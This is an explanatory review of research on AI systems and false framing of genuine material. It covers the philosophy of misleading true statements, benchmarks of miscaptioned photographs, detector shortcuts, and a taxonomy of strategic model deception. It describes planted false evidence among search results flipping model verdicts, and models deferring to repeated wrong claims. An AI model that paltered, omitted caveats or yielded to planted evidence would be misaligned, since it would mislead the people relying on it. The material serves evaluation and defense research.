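# Evaluating whether AI systems misrepresent genuine material through false framing

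## What it means to misrepresent a genuine source

False framing occurs when surrounding words, selection or placement lead a reader to a false belief about what genuine, unaltered material shows. The material may be a photograph, recording, quotation, document or dataset. For example, in May 2019 social media users shared a picture of an enormous outdoor crowd and captioned it as the audience at a Trump rally in Pennsylvania. Barry Z. Levine had taken the picture at Woodstock in August 1969, according to Snopes' *Does a Photograph of a Large Crowd Show a PA Trump Rally?* (2019).

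Images of concert crowds have repeatedly been presented as political rallies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that in May 2024 the political operative Roger Stone posted an image of a concert crowd on a beach in Rio de Janeiro as the turnout for a Trump rally in Wildwood, New Jersey. In February 2025 supporters of the Duterte family in the Philippines shared aerial photographs of a packed venue as a political rally in Cebu, and Davao Today's *FACT CHECK* traced them to a 2024 concert by the worship band Planetshakers. A video of a Planetshakers concert in Cebu also circulated as a party rally. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025) identified it with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online.

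Forensic software finds nothing in such cases. It checks for signs of tampering, such as duplicated regions or uneven compression, and for marks that image generators leave, but Levine's photograph has none of these. Its pixels are the same under the true caption and the false one, so any test that uses only the pixels must give the same result for both. Determining which caption is true requires the record of where and when the photograph first appeared.

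Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, make this distinction in their classification of misleading images on X. They put manipulated and fake images in their own categories. "Mismatch" covers real images that a post assigns to the wrong time, place, person or event, such as an image of a concert described as a protest. "Slanted" covers images that a post identifies correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from. Among 26,979 posts that X users had flagged with corrective notes, slanted images were the largest group, at over 7,000. Mismatches came third, behind images that merely decorated a false claim. A vision-language model assigned the labels, so these counts are approximate.

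### Forms of false framing

Text offers more ways to do this than photographs do. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event, date or place | Attaches real material to an occasion it does not come from | An editor runs a 2019 flood photograph with a story about last week's flood |
| Altered or displaced quotation | Changes a speaker's words, or moves accurate words to a different subject | A minister says "never again" about a budget error, and a headline applies it to immigration |
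| Dropped qualification | Removes a condition or hedge from a claim | "The bridge is safe below ten tonnes" becomes "The bridge is safe" |
| Overgeneralization | States a finding more broadly than the source does | A result in mice becomes a result in people |
| Misleading omission | Leaves out a fact without which the remaining true statements give a false impression | A report covers a firm's record sales and skips its record loss |
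| Opinion reported as fact | Drops the attribution | "The union called the offer insulting" becomes "The offer was insulting" |
| Unsupported citation | Cites a real work for a claim the work does not support | An article on obesity cites a survey that measured only commuting times |

The boundaries of these categories are loose. An altered quotation is a borderline case of misrepresenting a genuine source, because the altered quotation is not genuine, even if the speech was. Dropping "in mice" from a sentence is both a dropped qualification and an overgeneralization. The distinction between a dropped qualification and a misleading omission matters more for measurement. A qualification is usually part of the sentence it limits, so removing it changes that sentence. An omitted fact often has its own sentence, which a writer can delete while copying everything else word for word.

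### How true sentences convey falsehoods

Some of these forms do not require a false sentence. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) distinguished what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker "implicates", or conveys without saying. Hearers can infer what is implicated because they assume that speakers follow a Cooperative Principle, roughly that each contribution suits the purpose of the exchange. Grice spelled out the principle in maxims under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

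*Grice on Implicature* includes a case that shows how a true statement can mislead. A driver beside a stranded car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage around the corner." The driver assumes the reply is relevant, which it would be only if the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, and so concludes that it might. Now suppose the passer-by knows that the garage closed last year. The reply is still true, since the building is still there, but it gives the driver a false belief. The passer-by could have added "but it's shut" without self-contradiction, so the suggestion that the garage might be open is an implicature rather than a logical consequence of the words.

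Whether anyone is misled depends on how openly the speaker breaks the maxim. In another of Grice's examples, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The professor blatantly withholds what the reader needs, intending the reader to notice and infer that the pupil is weak at philosophy. Grice called this flouting a maxim and contrasted it with quietly violating one, which is liable to mislead. A summary that leaves out a caveat resembles the quiet violation because its reader assumes it includes anything important, and nothing in it signals the omission.

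Psychologists call doing this on purpose "paltering", which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression". The paper opens with Bill Clinton's answer to a question about Monica Lewinsky in January 1998: "There is not a sexual relationship." The present tense made this true, because the relationship had ended months before. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passive. A seller who never mentions a car's faulty transmission lies by omission, while one who answers a question about the transmission by truthfully saying how well the car started this morning is paltering.

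A half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out information that would change the conclusion. The term does not imply a motive, so it is safer for most AI output, where intention is hard to establish. "Paltering" implies intent and fits best where experimenters have given a model a reason to mislead.

### Author, relay and detector

An AI system can frame a genuine source falsely, repeat someone else's false framing, or be used to detect false framing, and each role needs its own test.

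To test a model as an author, a researcher gives it an accurate source, asks for a summary, headline or cited answer, and compares the result with the source, so any distortion comes from the model's writing. To test a model as a relay, the researcher starts with a false frame, such as a miscaptioned photograph in the prompt or a misleading web page that the model retrieves. The researcher has to know beforehand what is wrong with the frame, and records whether the model repeats, corrects or ignores it. To test a model as a detector, the researcher asks it to separate true pairings of material and text from false ones. The test set must contain both kinds, because a system that flags every caption would catch all the false ones without being able to tell them from the true ones.

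A model's good score in one role is weak evidence that it will do well in the others. For example, a model that rejects the Woodstock caption when someone asks whether it is accurate may still repeat it when someone asks for a lively description of "the crowd at the rally".

The relay role also shows why researchers need to distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. An accurate summary of Stone's post is therefore faithful to the post but wrong about New Jersey. If a model adds a correct fact from memory, the addition is factual but, on a strict reading, unfaithful.

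*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic metrics on 11 datasets, adopts that strict reading. It counts a text as consistent if all the factual information in the text agrees with the source, whether or not that information is true. It argues that truth about the "real world" depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever is judging, so checking agreement with a given text is a better-defined task. Under this definition, a text can leave out material from the source and still count as consistent. *TRUE* also uses "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, so a published factuality score may measure only faithfulness.

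### Terms of measurement

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Forty-eight women took the drug" entails "Some women took the drug". In natural language inference, the standard entailment task, a model decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most automatic faithfulness metrics estimate, in some form, whether the source entails the generated sentence.

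An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or classify another model's output, usually with the source and written instructions in the prompt. Judges can handle vaguer questions than entailment, such as "is this misleading?", but someone has to check their verdicts against human ones. Borenstein and colleagues used Qwen3.5 27B for a similar task, labelling how images in human posts misled. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of its labels and found 79.3 per cent correct. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for satire but fell below 60 per cent for posts that misrepresent an image's relevance to some other event, which is a form of false framing, though each of these figures rests on a small number of posts.

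Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Suppose 40 captions in a set of 100 are false, and a detector flags 20 captions, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 18/20, or 0.90, and its recall is 18/40, or 0.45. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector's F1 is 0.60, which is closer to the lower of its precision and recall than an ordinary average would be. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

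A low F1 score can have a simple cause, such as an instruction in the prompt. When Borenstein and colleagues compared their model's labels with those in AMMEBA, a dataset of professional fact-checks, F1 was between 0.61 and 0.83 for every category except wrong dates, where it was 0.26. The researchers suspect this was because their prompt told the model to choose "wrong place" whenever the place and date were both wrong.

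Kappa measures agreement between annotators after correcting for chance. If *p* is the share of items on which two people agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The correction can be large. In the same review, the two researchers judged a mixture of the model's real labels and random decoys. They agreed on 82.3 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.67. On the real labels alone they agreed on 80.3 per cent, but kappa dropped to 0.44 because most real labels were right, and two people who both answer "correct" most of the time will often agree by chance.

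Many image detectors rely on joint image-text embeddings. The best-known model of this kind, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers. It was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to place the lists for matching pairs close together, so the distance between two lists indicates how well the caption fits the visible content. "A huge crowd at a music festival" and "a huge crowd at a rally" both fit Levine's photograph fairly well, so a close match is poor evidence about which event it shows.

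### One passage in three versions

An invented passage helps to separate these ideas. Suppose a source reads:

> In a 12-week trial of 48 women over 60, the drug cut migraine days by 20 per cent. The benefit had disappeared four weeks after treatment ended.

Here are three versions of it that a writer or a model might produce.

- The changed number: "In a 12-week trial of 48 women over 60, the drug cut migraine days by 40 per cent. The benefit had disappeared four weeks after treatment ended."
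- The bare claim: "The drug cuts migraine days by 20 per cent."
- The excerpt: "In a 12-week trial of 48 women over 60, the drug cut migraine days by 20 per cent."

A reader who sees one of these versions without the source has no grounds to object to it. Almost anyone who has read the source would object to the changed number, though "wrong" seems a better word for it than "misleading". The bare claim keeps the right figure but omits the trial, its length and the women's age, so a small result in one group reads as a general property of the drug. Whether the source entails this claim is debatable, and annotators may well disagree, because "The drug cuts migraine days" could mean that it did so in some trial or that it does so for people in general.

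The excerpt is harder to judge because it is a true, verbatim quotation, so the source entails it. By Grice's reasoning, though, a patient will assume that a summary of a drug trial mentions anything that bears on taking the drug, and will take the omission to mean that the benefit showed no sign of fading. The excerpt might serve her worse than the version with the changed number, which doubles the effect but warns her that it fades.

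One could reasonably object that the excerpt describes a 12-week trial and is not presented as covering week 16, so a statistician collecting 12-week results would find nothing missing. Whether an omission misleads depends on who is reading and what they want to know. Comparing two texts therefore cannot fully settle the question, and evaluators also have to find out what readers conclude.

### Where the misuse of real citations fits

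*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a taxonomy of deception by language models that covers this kind of distortion. It defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so a model can deceive without having intentions. The taxonomy classifies cases by whether the output is "behavioral" (a side effect of training) or "strategic" (selected by the model to advance an objective), by which of seven things the output misrepresents, ranging from facts about the world to the sources of information, and by the mechanism.

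The taxonomy has three mechanisms. Fabrication produces false content. Omission leaves out relevant true information, such as an important caveat. Pragmatic distortion misleads with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. The changed number in the migraine passage is fabrication. The excerpt could count as either omission or pragmatic distortion, because it withholds a caveat and also misleads through a true statement, so anyone who counts benchmarks by mechanism will have to make some arbitrary choices.

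Shi and colleagues classify "real citations used out of context" under both attribution and pragmatic distortion. In their example, a model quotes a paper accurately but uses the quotation to support a claim the paper does not back. The strategic counterpart is the selective use of real sources. An invented reference is fabrication, and it is much easier to catch than a misused real one because a search will show that the work does not exist.

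Shi and colleagues also coded 50 existing benchmarks by the same scheme. Only 18 per cent test omission. Three address pragmatic distortion, though none as its main subject: WOLF studies models playing a social deduction game, ELEPHANT studies flattery that affirms a user's own framing, and PersuSafety studies unethical persuasion. Another three concern attribution, but all are coded as testing fabrication alone, so no benchmark in the sample covers the misleading use of a real citation. They write that every benchmark tests fabrication, a slight overstatement because their table lists AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, under omission only.

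They attribute the gap to the practical difficulty of testing. To test for omission, a benchmark designer must specify what the model should have included, and to test for pragmatic distortion, the designer must judge what a recipient would infer. Both are much harder than checking a statement against a known answer. They recommend that designers of factual benchmarks add parallel versions that test whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

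The count is informative about benchmarks that Shi and colleagues regard as tests of deception in text, but it is a poor guide to research on false framing as a whole. They excluded image-based systems, and researchers have been building datasets of real photographs with false captions since at least 2021.

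## Benchmarks of real photographs with false captions

Fact-checkers who investigate a misleading image usually find a false description rather than a doctored picture. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) established this by surveying 135,838 English-language fact checks from 166 websites. The team, most of whom worked at Google, employed 83 raters, who relied on the fact-checkers' findings rather than their own judgement. The raters first recorded whether a claim depended on an image, a video or an audio recording. If the fact check linked to the original post or an archived copy, and the post included an image, they then recorded how the image misled. The main round of this second step covered 32,320 claim-image pairs.

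About 80 per cent of the recent claims depended on media. For images, the survey separates content manipulation, where someone alters or generates the pixels, from context manipulation, where someone misdescribes what the image shows or where it came from. Another category is images that only carry a written claim. Context manipulation was the most common type at every point with enough data, and was still the majority in November 2023, when the raters stopped. The paper plots these shares over time but doesn't give exact percentages.

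In most of the context manipulations, the false description was text laid over the photograph. About 40 per cent fitted none of the survey's narrower labels, which cover false dates, places, identities and circumstances. Real cases are therefore messier than the typical test item, which is a clean photograph beside a separate sentence.

The survey also covers only claims that fact-checkers considered worth checking, and it ends in the year when AI-generated images began to rise quickly. On X, Borenstein and colleagues found more slanted images than mismatched ones. When they applied the same labels, with the same model, to 3,629 images from AMMeBa, mismatches were the most common, mostly images of the wrong event or the wrong person. The difference therefore seems to come from the material rather than the labelling. Part of it comes from sampling, since the researchers took from AMMeBa only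 images that played an active role in the deception, which removed most of the decorative ones. Fact-checkers may also prefer cases they can settle by finding the original photograph.

Two posts from their dataset show how different the cases can be. One, from 2025, announced "Yemen is READY!" above a picture of a Houthi military parade held in September 2023. Anyone who finds an earlier copy of the picture can see what is wrong. The other said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app was now banned on all Apple and Google devices, and attached a screenshot of a headline about app stores in Italy and some other countries. The screenshot concerns the right event and the right company, so tracing its history doesn't expose the error. A checker has to notice that the claim about all devices goes further than the headline. Almost all the benchmarks described below test for the kind of error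 in the Yemen post.

### How researchers make the test pairs

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled examples, more than anyone has collected by hand from fact checks. So researchers have mostly made them from VisualNews, an archive of about 1.26 million captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post.

The easiest method is random mismatch, which doesn't require anyone to write or check captions. A program leaves some pairs intact and labels them true, then gives other photographs a caption drawn at random and labels those false. The mismatch can be obvious, as when a caption about a tax bill appears under a picture of a footballer. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) measured how little a detector learns from such pairs. A detector trained on random mismatches within the same news topic reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on new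 pairs of the same kind. It scored 51.5 per cent, against 50 for guessing, on COSMOS, a test set that includes real cases from the fact-checking site Snopes.

NewsCLIPpings, which Grace Luo, Trevor Darrell and Anna Rohrbach released in 2021, makes the mismatch harder to see. For each story, a program searches the archive for a photograph or caption from a different story that could plausibly match. Some searches rank candidates by CLIP similarity, while others look for the same person in another story or for a similar kind of place. A caption about a senator's speech might appear under a photograph of the same senator at a different event. The version most papers use has 85,360 pairs, half of them correctly matched.

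Every photograph and caption in NewsCLIPpings is accurate in its original pairing, so neither alone shows whether a new pairing is false. Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed this on one portion of the dataset, where a detector given only captions scored 50.0 per cent, one given only images scored 53.7 per cent, and one given both scored 84.3 per cent.

This fairness makes the benchmark less realistic. The "false" caption in NewsCLIPpings is a true sentence about something else, whereas the caption placing the Woodstock crowd in Pennsylvania was a false sentence written about that photograph. Some datasets are closer to the Woodstock case because they keep the photograph and replace a name, place or date in its caption. However, automatic replacement seems to leave traces in the wording. On one such dataset, the caption-only detector reached 82.6 per cent, not far below the 91.2 per cent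 of the version that also saw the images.

Fact-checked cases are realistic but have other problems. The COSMOS test set has 1,700 pairs, with the misleading half taken from Snopes and the true half from news outlets. On this set, the best detector in the VERITE experiments used only the caption and scored 72.6 per cent. A version with the same training data that could also use the image scored 61.8 per cent. In 41 per cent of the 200 pairs the researchers read, the image only loosely illustrated a false claim, such as a claim about dead people voting. A model can reject such a claim from the words alone, so a good score on COSMOS is weak evidence that it can match pictures to captions.

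VERITE was the researchers' attempt at a fairer test. They collected 338 articles in which Snopes or Reuters had examined a miscaptioned image, and took the photograph, the false caption and the true one from each. They deleted words such as "allegedly" that might reveal the answer, and rewrote the false caption to match the style of the true one. One photograph shows a collapsed railway bridge near Murmansk in June 2020, which a false caption attributed to the war in Ukraine in 2022. The researchers then searched Google Images for "collapsed railway bridge", found a picture of one in Chile, and placed it under the true caption about Murmansk.

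Each article yields up to three pairs: the photograph with its true caption, the photograph with its false caption, and the true caption with a wrong photograph. Every photograph from the articles appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, as does nearly every true caption. The researchers call this modality balancing. A model that ignores the image cannot tell the Murmansk bridge from the Chilean one, and a model that ignores the caption cannot tell whether the caption is true. The set has 1,000 pairs.

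Detectors trained on manufactured data did badly on VERITE. The best one correctly classified 52.1 per cent of pairs as true, miscaptioned or out-of-context, where chance is about 33 per cent, and it recognised only a third of the miscaptioned images. These results are from 2023 and are now mainly of interest for the contrast between the two kinds of false pair. Only the miscaptioned images had circulated with the claim they are paired with in the test. The researchers made the out-of-context pairs by hand, much as a program made NewsCLIPpings. The label "real-world benchmark" therefore fits about half of VERITE's false pairs.

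Later datasets cover more types of deception. MMFakeBench, for example, covers twelve, including edited and AI-generated images as well as repurposed ones. It is hard to tell from an overall score on such a mixture how well a detector handles genuine photographs, because spotting synthetic images can account for much of the score.

### Checking the picture and checking its history

A detector can use just the photograph and its caption. It can flag a caption whose embedding is far from the photograph's, or, if it is a vision-language model, describe the photograph and look for contradictions with the caption. This catches a caption about a blizzard under a picture of a sunny beach, but misses the Woodstock caption unless the model happens to recognise the photograph.

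The other approach is to look up the photograph's history, as fact-checkers do. Sahar Abdelnabi, Rakibul Hasan and Mario Fritz made this possible at scale in 2022 by adding search results to NewsCLIPpings. For each pair, their software submitted the photograph to a reverse image search and saved text from the pages where it appeared. It also submitted the caption to an image search and saved the pictures it returned. A detector can then compare the caption with the saved text and the photograph with the saved pictures. If older pages place a photograph at a festival in 1969, a caption about a rally in 2019 conflicts with them. Their detector scored 84.7 per cent.

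SNIFFER, from 2024, combines the two approaches in a vision-language model. Its developers trained an existing model, InstructBLIP, to write news captions. They then trained it to detect mismatches, using instructions generated by GPT-4 that focused on names. The system compares the caption with the photograph and with the search results, then gives a verdict with an explanation. Its accuracy on NewsCLIPpings was 88.4 per cent.

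Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CMIE*, tested whether such training was necessary by giving GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, the 7,264 test pairs from NewsCLIPpings with no examples to learn from. It classified 83 per cent of the pairs correctly, recognising 89 per cent of the true ones but only 76 per cent of the false ones. It tended to accept a pair if the picture and caption shared a general subject and did not obviously contradict each other. Its training data may also have included some of these news photographs with their original captions, in which case part of its score comes from memory.

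The researchers then added the titles of web pages on which each photograph had appeared. Accuracy rose only to 85 per cent. GPT-4o caught more of the false pairs, 86 per cent, but accepted fewer of the true ones, 83 per cent. Li and colleagues traced the disappointing gain to two failures:

- GPT-4o lost sight of indirect links between picture and caption. A newspaper might reasonably illustrate a story about tariffs with a photograph of an idle factory. Given search results, the model tended to ask only whether the pair matched the titles, and stopped asking why an editor might have put the two together.
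- It gave irrelevant evidence too much weight. A title can concern the photograph without bearing on the point that the caption gets right or wrong.

CMIE addresses both with extra prompts and no further training. GPT-4o first generates a reason why the picture and caption might belong together and scores how strong that connection is. It next rates each page title by its relevance to the connection. It then gives a verdict based on the connection, the rated titles and a list of people and things that Google's image-recognition service associates with the photograph. Accuracy with plain search results was 85 per cent. Stating the connection raised it to 87, rating the titles raised it to 90, and adding the list raised it to 91. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the same titles more carefully.

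Asking a model why a picture and caption might belong together can lead it to justify a false match, especially when the false caption is skilfully written. NewsCLIPpings limits this risk because its false captions describe other events.

*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) again examines only the image and its caption. It uses DGM4+, a set of about 5,000 image-caption pairs. Two-fifths of the training pairs are authentic, and in the rest the caption tells a substantially different story or changes descriptive details. The system combines SigLIP, a joint image-text model similar to CLIP, with DINOv2, which encodes only the picture, and feeds the result into Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The researchers adjusted about 0.12 per cent of that model's parameters. The system predicts whether the pair is authentic, what kind of change was made, and which words of the caption mislead.

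MiD-VLM's F1 for the first of those predictions was 0.968 on the 750 validation pairs. Its accuracy on DGM4+ was 96.1 per cent, against 19.1 for the published baseline, an earlier system called HAMMER. But HAMMER was built to detect local edits such as swapped faces, and a score so far below guessing suggests that it was performing a different task. The researchers' own tests with parts of MiD-VLM removed are more informative. With SigLIP as the only encoder, F1 was 0.977, slightly higher than for the full system, so a measure of how well picture and caption fit was enough for the yes-or-no question. The pairs include implausible scenes, which a model can reject without knowing anything about the event, so the score is weak evidence that the system can detect a plausible caption with the wrong date.

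The full system improved the marking of misleading words but marked none in 207 of the 446 manipulated pairs. This is a serious gap for an editor correcting a caption, who must find the error alone when the system gives a verdict of "manipulated" but marks no words.

### What a high score can conceal

A detector can score well without examining whether a caption is true. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) describes one that takes each photograph and caption, along with the best-matching picture and text from the search results, encodes all four with CLIP and calculates the six similarities between them. A small neural network receives only those six numbers, so it cannot check the names, dates or places in the caption. It scored 90.0 per cent on NewsCLIPpings, ahead of SNIFFER's 88.4.

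The way the benchmark was built explains the result. The program that made the false pairs searched for a good match, but the original match was usually better. The median similarity between photograph and caption was 0.27 for true pairs and 0.19 for false ones, and this measure alone was enough to classify pairs with 80.7 per cent accuracy. Search results widened the gap because the true pairs come from four large news outlets, and a search for the caption often finds the photograph published with it. The median similarity between the photograph and the best picture from the search was 0.91 for true pairs and 0.69 for false ones. A related classifier trained on the six numbers kept its performance with only 710 training examples, which suggests that it learned a very simple rule.

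On VERITE, the researchers then tried both the same rule and a larger model that used the CLIP encodings and the six similarities. The table gives the share of false pairs each detected.

| False pairs | Where they came from | Small network | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | A program swapped the photograph or caption | 87.7% | 93.3% |
| VERITE, out-of-context | Researchers swapped the photograph by hand | 70.8% | 69.2% |
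| VERITE, miscaptioned | Fact-checkers found the false caption in circulation | 12.4% | 13.0% |

Both detectors accepted about seven in eight of the captions that had actually misled people. Their accuracy on a mixture of true and miscaptioned pairs was between 51 and 52 per cent. One of the similarities, between the caption and the text that a search returned, was higher for miscaptioned photographs (a median of 0.46) than for correctly captioned ones (0.32), when it should have been lower. A likely reason is that a widely shared false caption appears on many pages, including the fact checks that quote it to refute it.

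This experiment shows that NewsCLIPpings cannot separate the two abilities, since a system with no access to facts does about as well as systems that have it. A score of 91 per cent on the benchmark should therefore carry little weight until the same system has been tested on captions that people wrote to go with the wrong photograph. The experiment does not prove that SNIFFER or CMIE follows the same rule. A language model that reads "June 2020" on an old page can detect the conflict with a caption about 2022, which six similarity scores cannot express.

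A Nepali dataset shows that collecting real captions does not remove shortcuts. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) contains 545 images from Nepali misinformation cases, mostly from fact-checking organisations, each matched with a true and a false caption, for 1,090 image-caption pairs. A model given only the captions reached a macro-F1 of 94.65 per cent, while the best model given both captions and images reached 94.56. When Khatiwada gave trained copies of the second model the wrong images, or plain black ones, no copy changed more than one of its 228 answers.

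Much of the signal came from punctuation. A full stop or a danda, the vertical stroke that closes a sentence in Nepali, ended 97.8 per cent of the true captions but only 10.8 per cent of the false ones. Khatiwada had copied both captions word for word from the fact-checking articles, where the claim probably tends to appear as a headline-like fragment and the explanation as a full sentence. A simple statistical model given only features such as punctuation and script scored 92.5. After Khatiwada removed all punctuation and retrained the two neural models, their scores fell to 73.9 and 72.6.

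Simpler models scored only 66 or 67 on the same stripped captions, so the wording still contained some clue to whether a caption was true. Using that clue may not require knowledge of events, because phrases such as "misleading" or "claim is false" remained in 30 per cent of the true captions and 16 per cent of the false ones, and the true captions were usually longer.

NepOOC balances its images by using each one once with each label, so an image-only model can do no better than chance. It does not balance its captions, and a model that sees only the captions can still succeed. VERITE takes two tedious steps to prevent this, rewriting captions and adding a second photograph for each true caption. Khatiwada recommends that every such benchmark report a caption-only baseline and one based on caption style. Both take little work, and either would have exposed the problem in NepOOC before anyone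 compared architectures.

### Regenerated pictures and planted evidence

Detectors that depend on a photograph's history are vulnerable when that history is missing or false. Li, Wu and colleagues, largely the same group that produced CMIE, tested both conditions in *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026). They started with 2,000 true and 2,000 false pairs from NewsCLIPpings and expanded them to 16,000 items by rewriting captions, regenerating pictures, or both.

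In the main test, the researchers kept the captions but used the image generator FLUX.1 Redux to replace each photograph with a new picture of similar content. Human reviewers agreed that more than 96 per cent of a sample of the altered items kept their core meaning. The researchers then planted a piece of false evidence among the search results, to imitate someone who fills the web with pages that support a lie or discredit a true report. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first three systems are general-purpose models and the last three specialised detectors.

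| System | Original photographs | Regenerated pictures | Regenerated pictures and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |

Regenerating a picture causes errors in two ways. The new picture has no earlier copies online, so a reverse image search returns loosely related pages or nothing useful. Small visual changes also alter how the model interprets the picture. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted a photograph connected with Prince Harry's military service under its genuine caption, but rejected the regenerated version because the picture now seemed to be about a helicopter, which the caption did not mention. Rewording the captions made little difference.

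Some of the fall in accuracy depends on how "true" is defined. When Li and colleagues regenerated the photograph in a true pair, they still labelled the pair as real news. Yet a synthetic picture under a news caption is not a record of the event, and many editors would want a detector to flag it. GPT-4o-mini's results are consistent with that reading. It recognised 75.6 per cent of the true pairs with their original photographs but only 35.7 per cent after regeneration, while its detection of false pairs rose slightly, from 91.1 to 93.1 per cent. The definition is a weaker defence of SNIFFER and CMIE, because they also missed more of the false pairs.

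The planted evidence produced a clearer failure, and one closer to the subject of false framing. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a picture of a horse with a caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson and his Gold Cup winner, Bobs Worth. It correctly rejected the pair when given the ordinary search results, but accepted it when an invented title about Henderson's celebrations was at the top of the list, and cited that title as support. The paper describes specialised detectors as steadier under this attack. That holds for CMIE and SNIFFER, but LEMMA lost 27 points, more than any other system in the table.

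Li and colleagues posed a different problem for detectors by having GPT-4o invent a story and then generating an image to match it. In one case, a detector approved an invented report that Trump had praised a convention speech by Ted Cruz. It had checked that the image and text agreed, and the generated image showed a crowd at a political event.

These systems use models from early 2025 or before. Current models would probably misread fewer pictures, but that would not restore a missing search history, and a model would still have to choose which of several conflicting pages to rely on.

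### From a benchmark score to a claim about a model

Even a genuine accuracy of 90 per cent is less useful in practice than it appears, because half the pairs in most of these tests are false. The small network from the similarity experiment passed 92.2 per cent of the true pairs in NewsCLIPpings and caught 87.7 per cent of the false ones. Suppose an agency ran it on 10,000 captioned photographs, of which 100 were miscaptioned, and it performed just as well. It would catch about 88 of the 100 but also flag about 770 of the 9,900 correct captions, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. The agency could still use it to decide which photographs a person should check first, but not to label photographs unsupervised.

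Within those limits, a high score on NewsCLIPpings shows that a model used as a detector can tell a photograph's own caption from a similar one. A high score on VERITE's miscaptioned pairs, with the balancing intact, would show more, because the model would have to connect a particular photograph with a particular false statement. None of the benchmarks covers the slanted posts that were most common on X.

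In all these benchmarks, the researcher supplies the caption and the model returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation, so they don't measure the captions a model writes. A person who asks a model for a caption may supply the false date or place in the request, and researchers have to study that situation with separate experiments.

The AAAI paper unintentionally illustrates the gap. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write false stories for genuine news photographs, and it did. The same model had scored 83 per cent at detecting mismatched captions in the CMIE study. The AAAI paper's results record how often detectors caught the invented stories. Measuring how often a model misdescribes a photograph without being asked to would require pictures with a documented date, place and subject, ordinary requests for captions, and a count of the false or missing details in the replies.

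## Experiments that give models a misleading frame or a reason to build one

Some studies test whether a frame changes a model's ordinary answers, descriptions or ratings, whereas caption benchmarks test how it judges someone else's frame. The experimenter gives the model the same genuine material twice, with different words around it, and measures how much the output changes. If the model reads a photograph correctly when it appears alone but incorrectly when it appears beside a false sentence, the sentence is the most likely cause.

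This comparison needs a good baseline, because a model that cannot read a chart will misdescribe it under any caption. Some experimenters therefore keep only the items that the model first got right. This creates a smaller problem, since some of those right answers are lucky guesses, which a misleading caption can easily change.

Most of these experiments give the model a misleading frame and test whether it passes the frame on. In a few, the model gets only facts and a motive to mislead, so it has to come up with any misleading frame itself.

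### False words beside a real picture

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested 11 vision-language models on their ConText-VQA dataset. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. For each of these, they picked the most plausible wrong option and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four messages arguing for it. One question is about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird is flying, and the messages argue that it is sitting. One message simply insists, another cites the bird's "stationary posture" and the lack of motion blur, a third claims expertise in image processing, and the last appeals to a sense of calm.

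Every model started at 100 per cent accuracy. After one message, accuracy fell by an average of 48.2 percentage points, but the results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.6 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 69.9 per cent and GPT-4o-mini only 16.3 per cent. Further messages lowered accuracy again, but the first caused most of the fall.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the experiment measures deference as well as perception. The model's accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent or above against the three messages that offered an argument or an appeal, but dropped to 26.4 per cent when the message only repeated the wrong answer. Repetition contains no evidence about the bird, so a model that accepts the wrong answer may just be agreeing with the user. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes and accepted only one of the listed options, so a model could not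 tactfully reply that the bird looked airborne and ask what the user meant. An instruction to examine the image carefully raised the average accuracy of the four proprietary models by only 4.4 to 8.6 points.

Unlike most false captions, these messages can be disproved just by looking at the image. Anyone can see that the bird is flying, but nothing visible in the Woodstock photograph rules out Pennsylvania. A model could therefore resist every one of these messages and still accept the rally caption.

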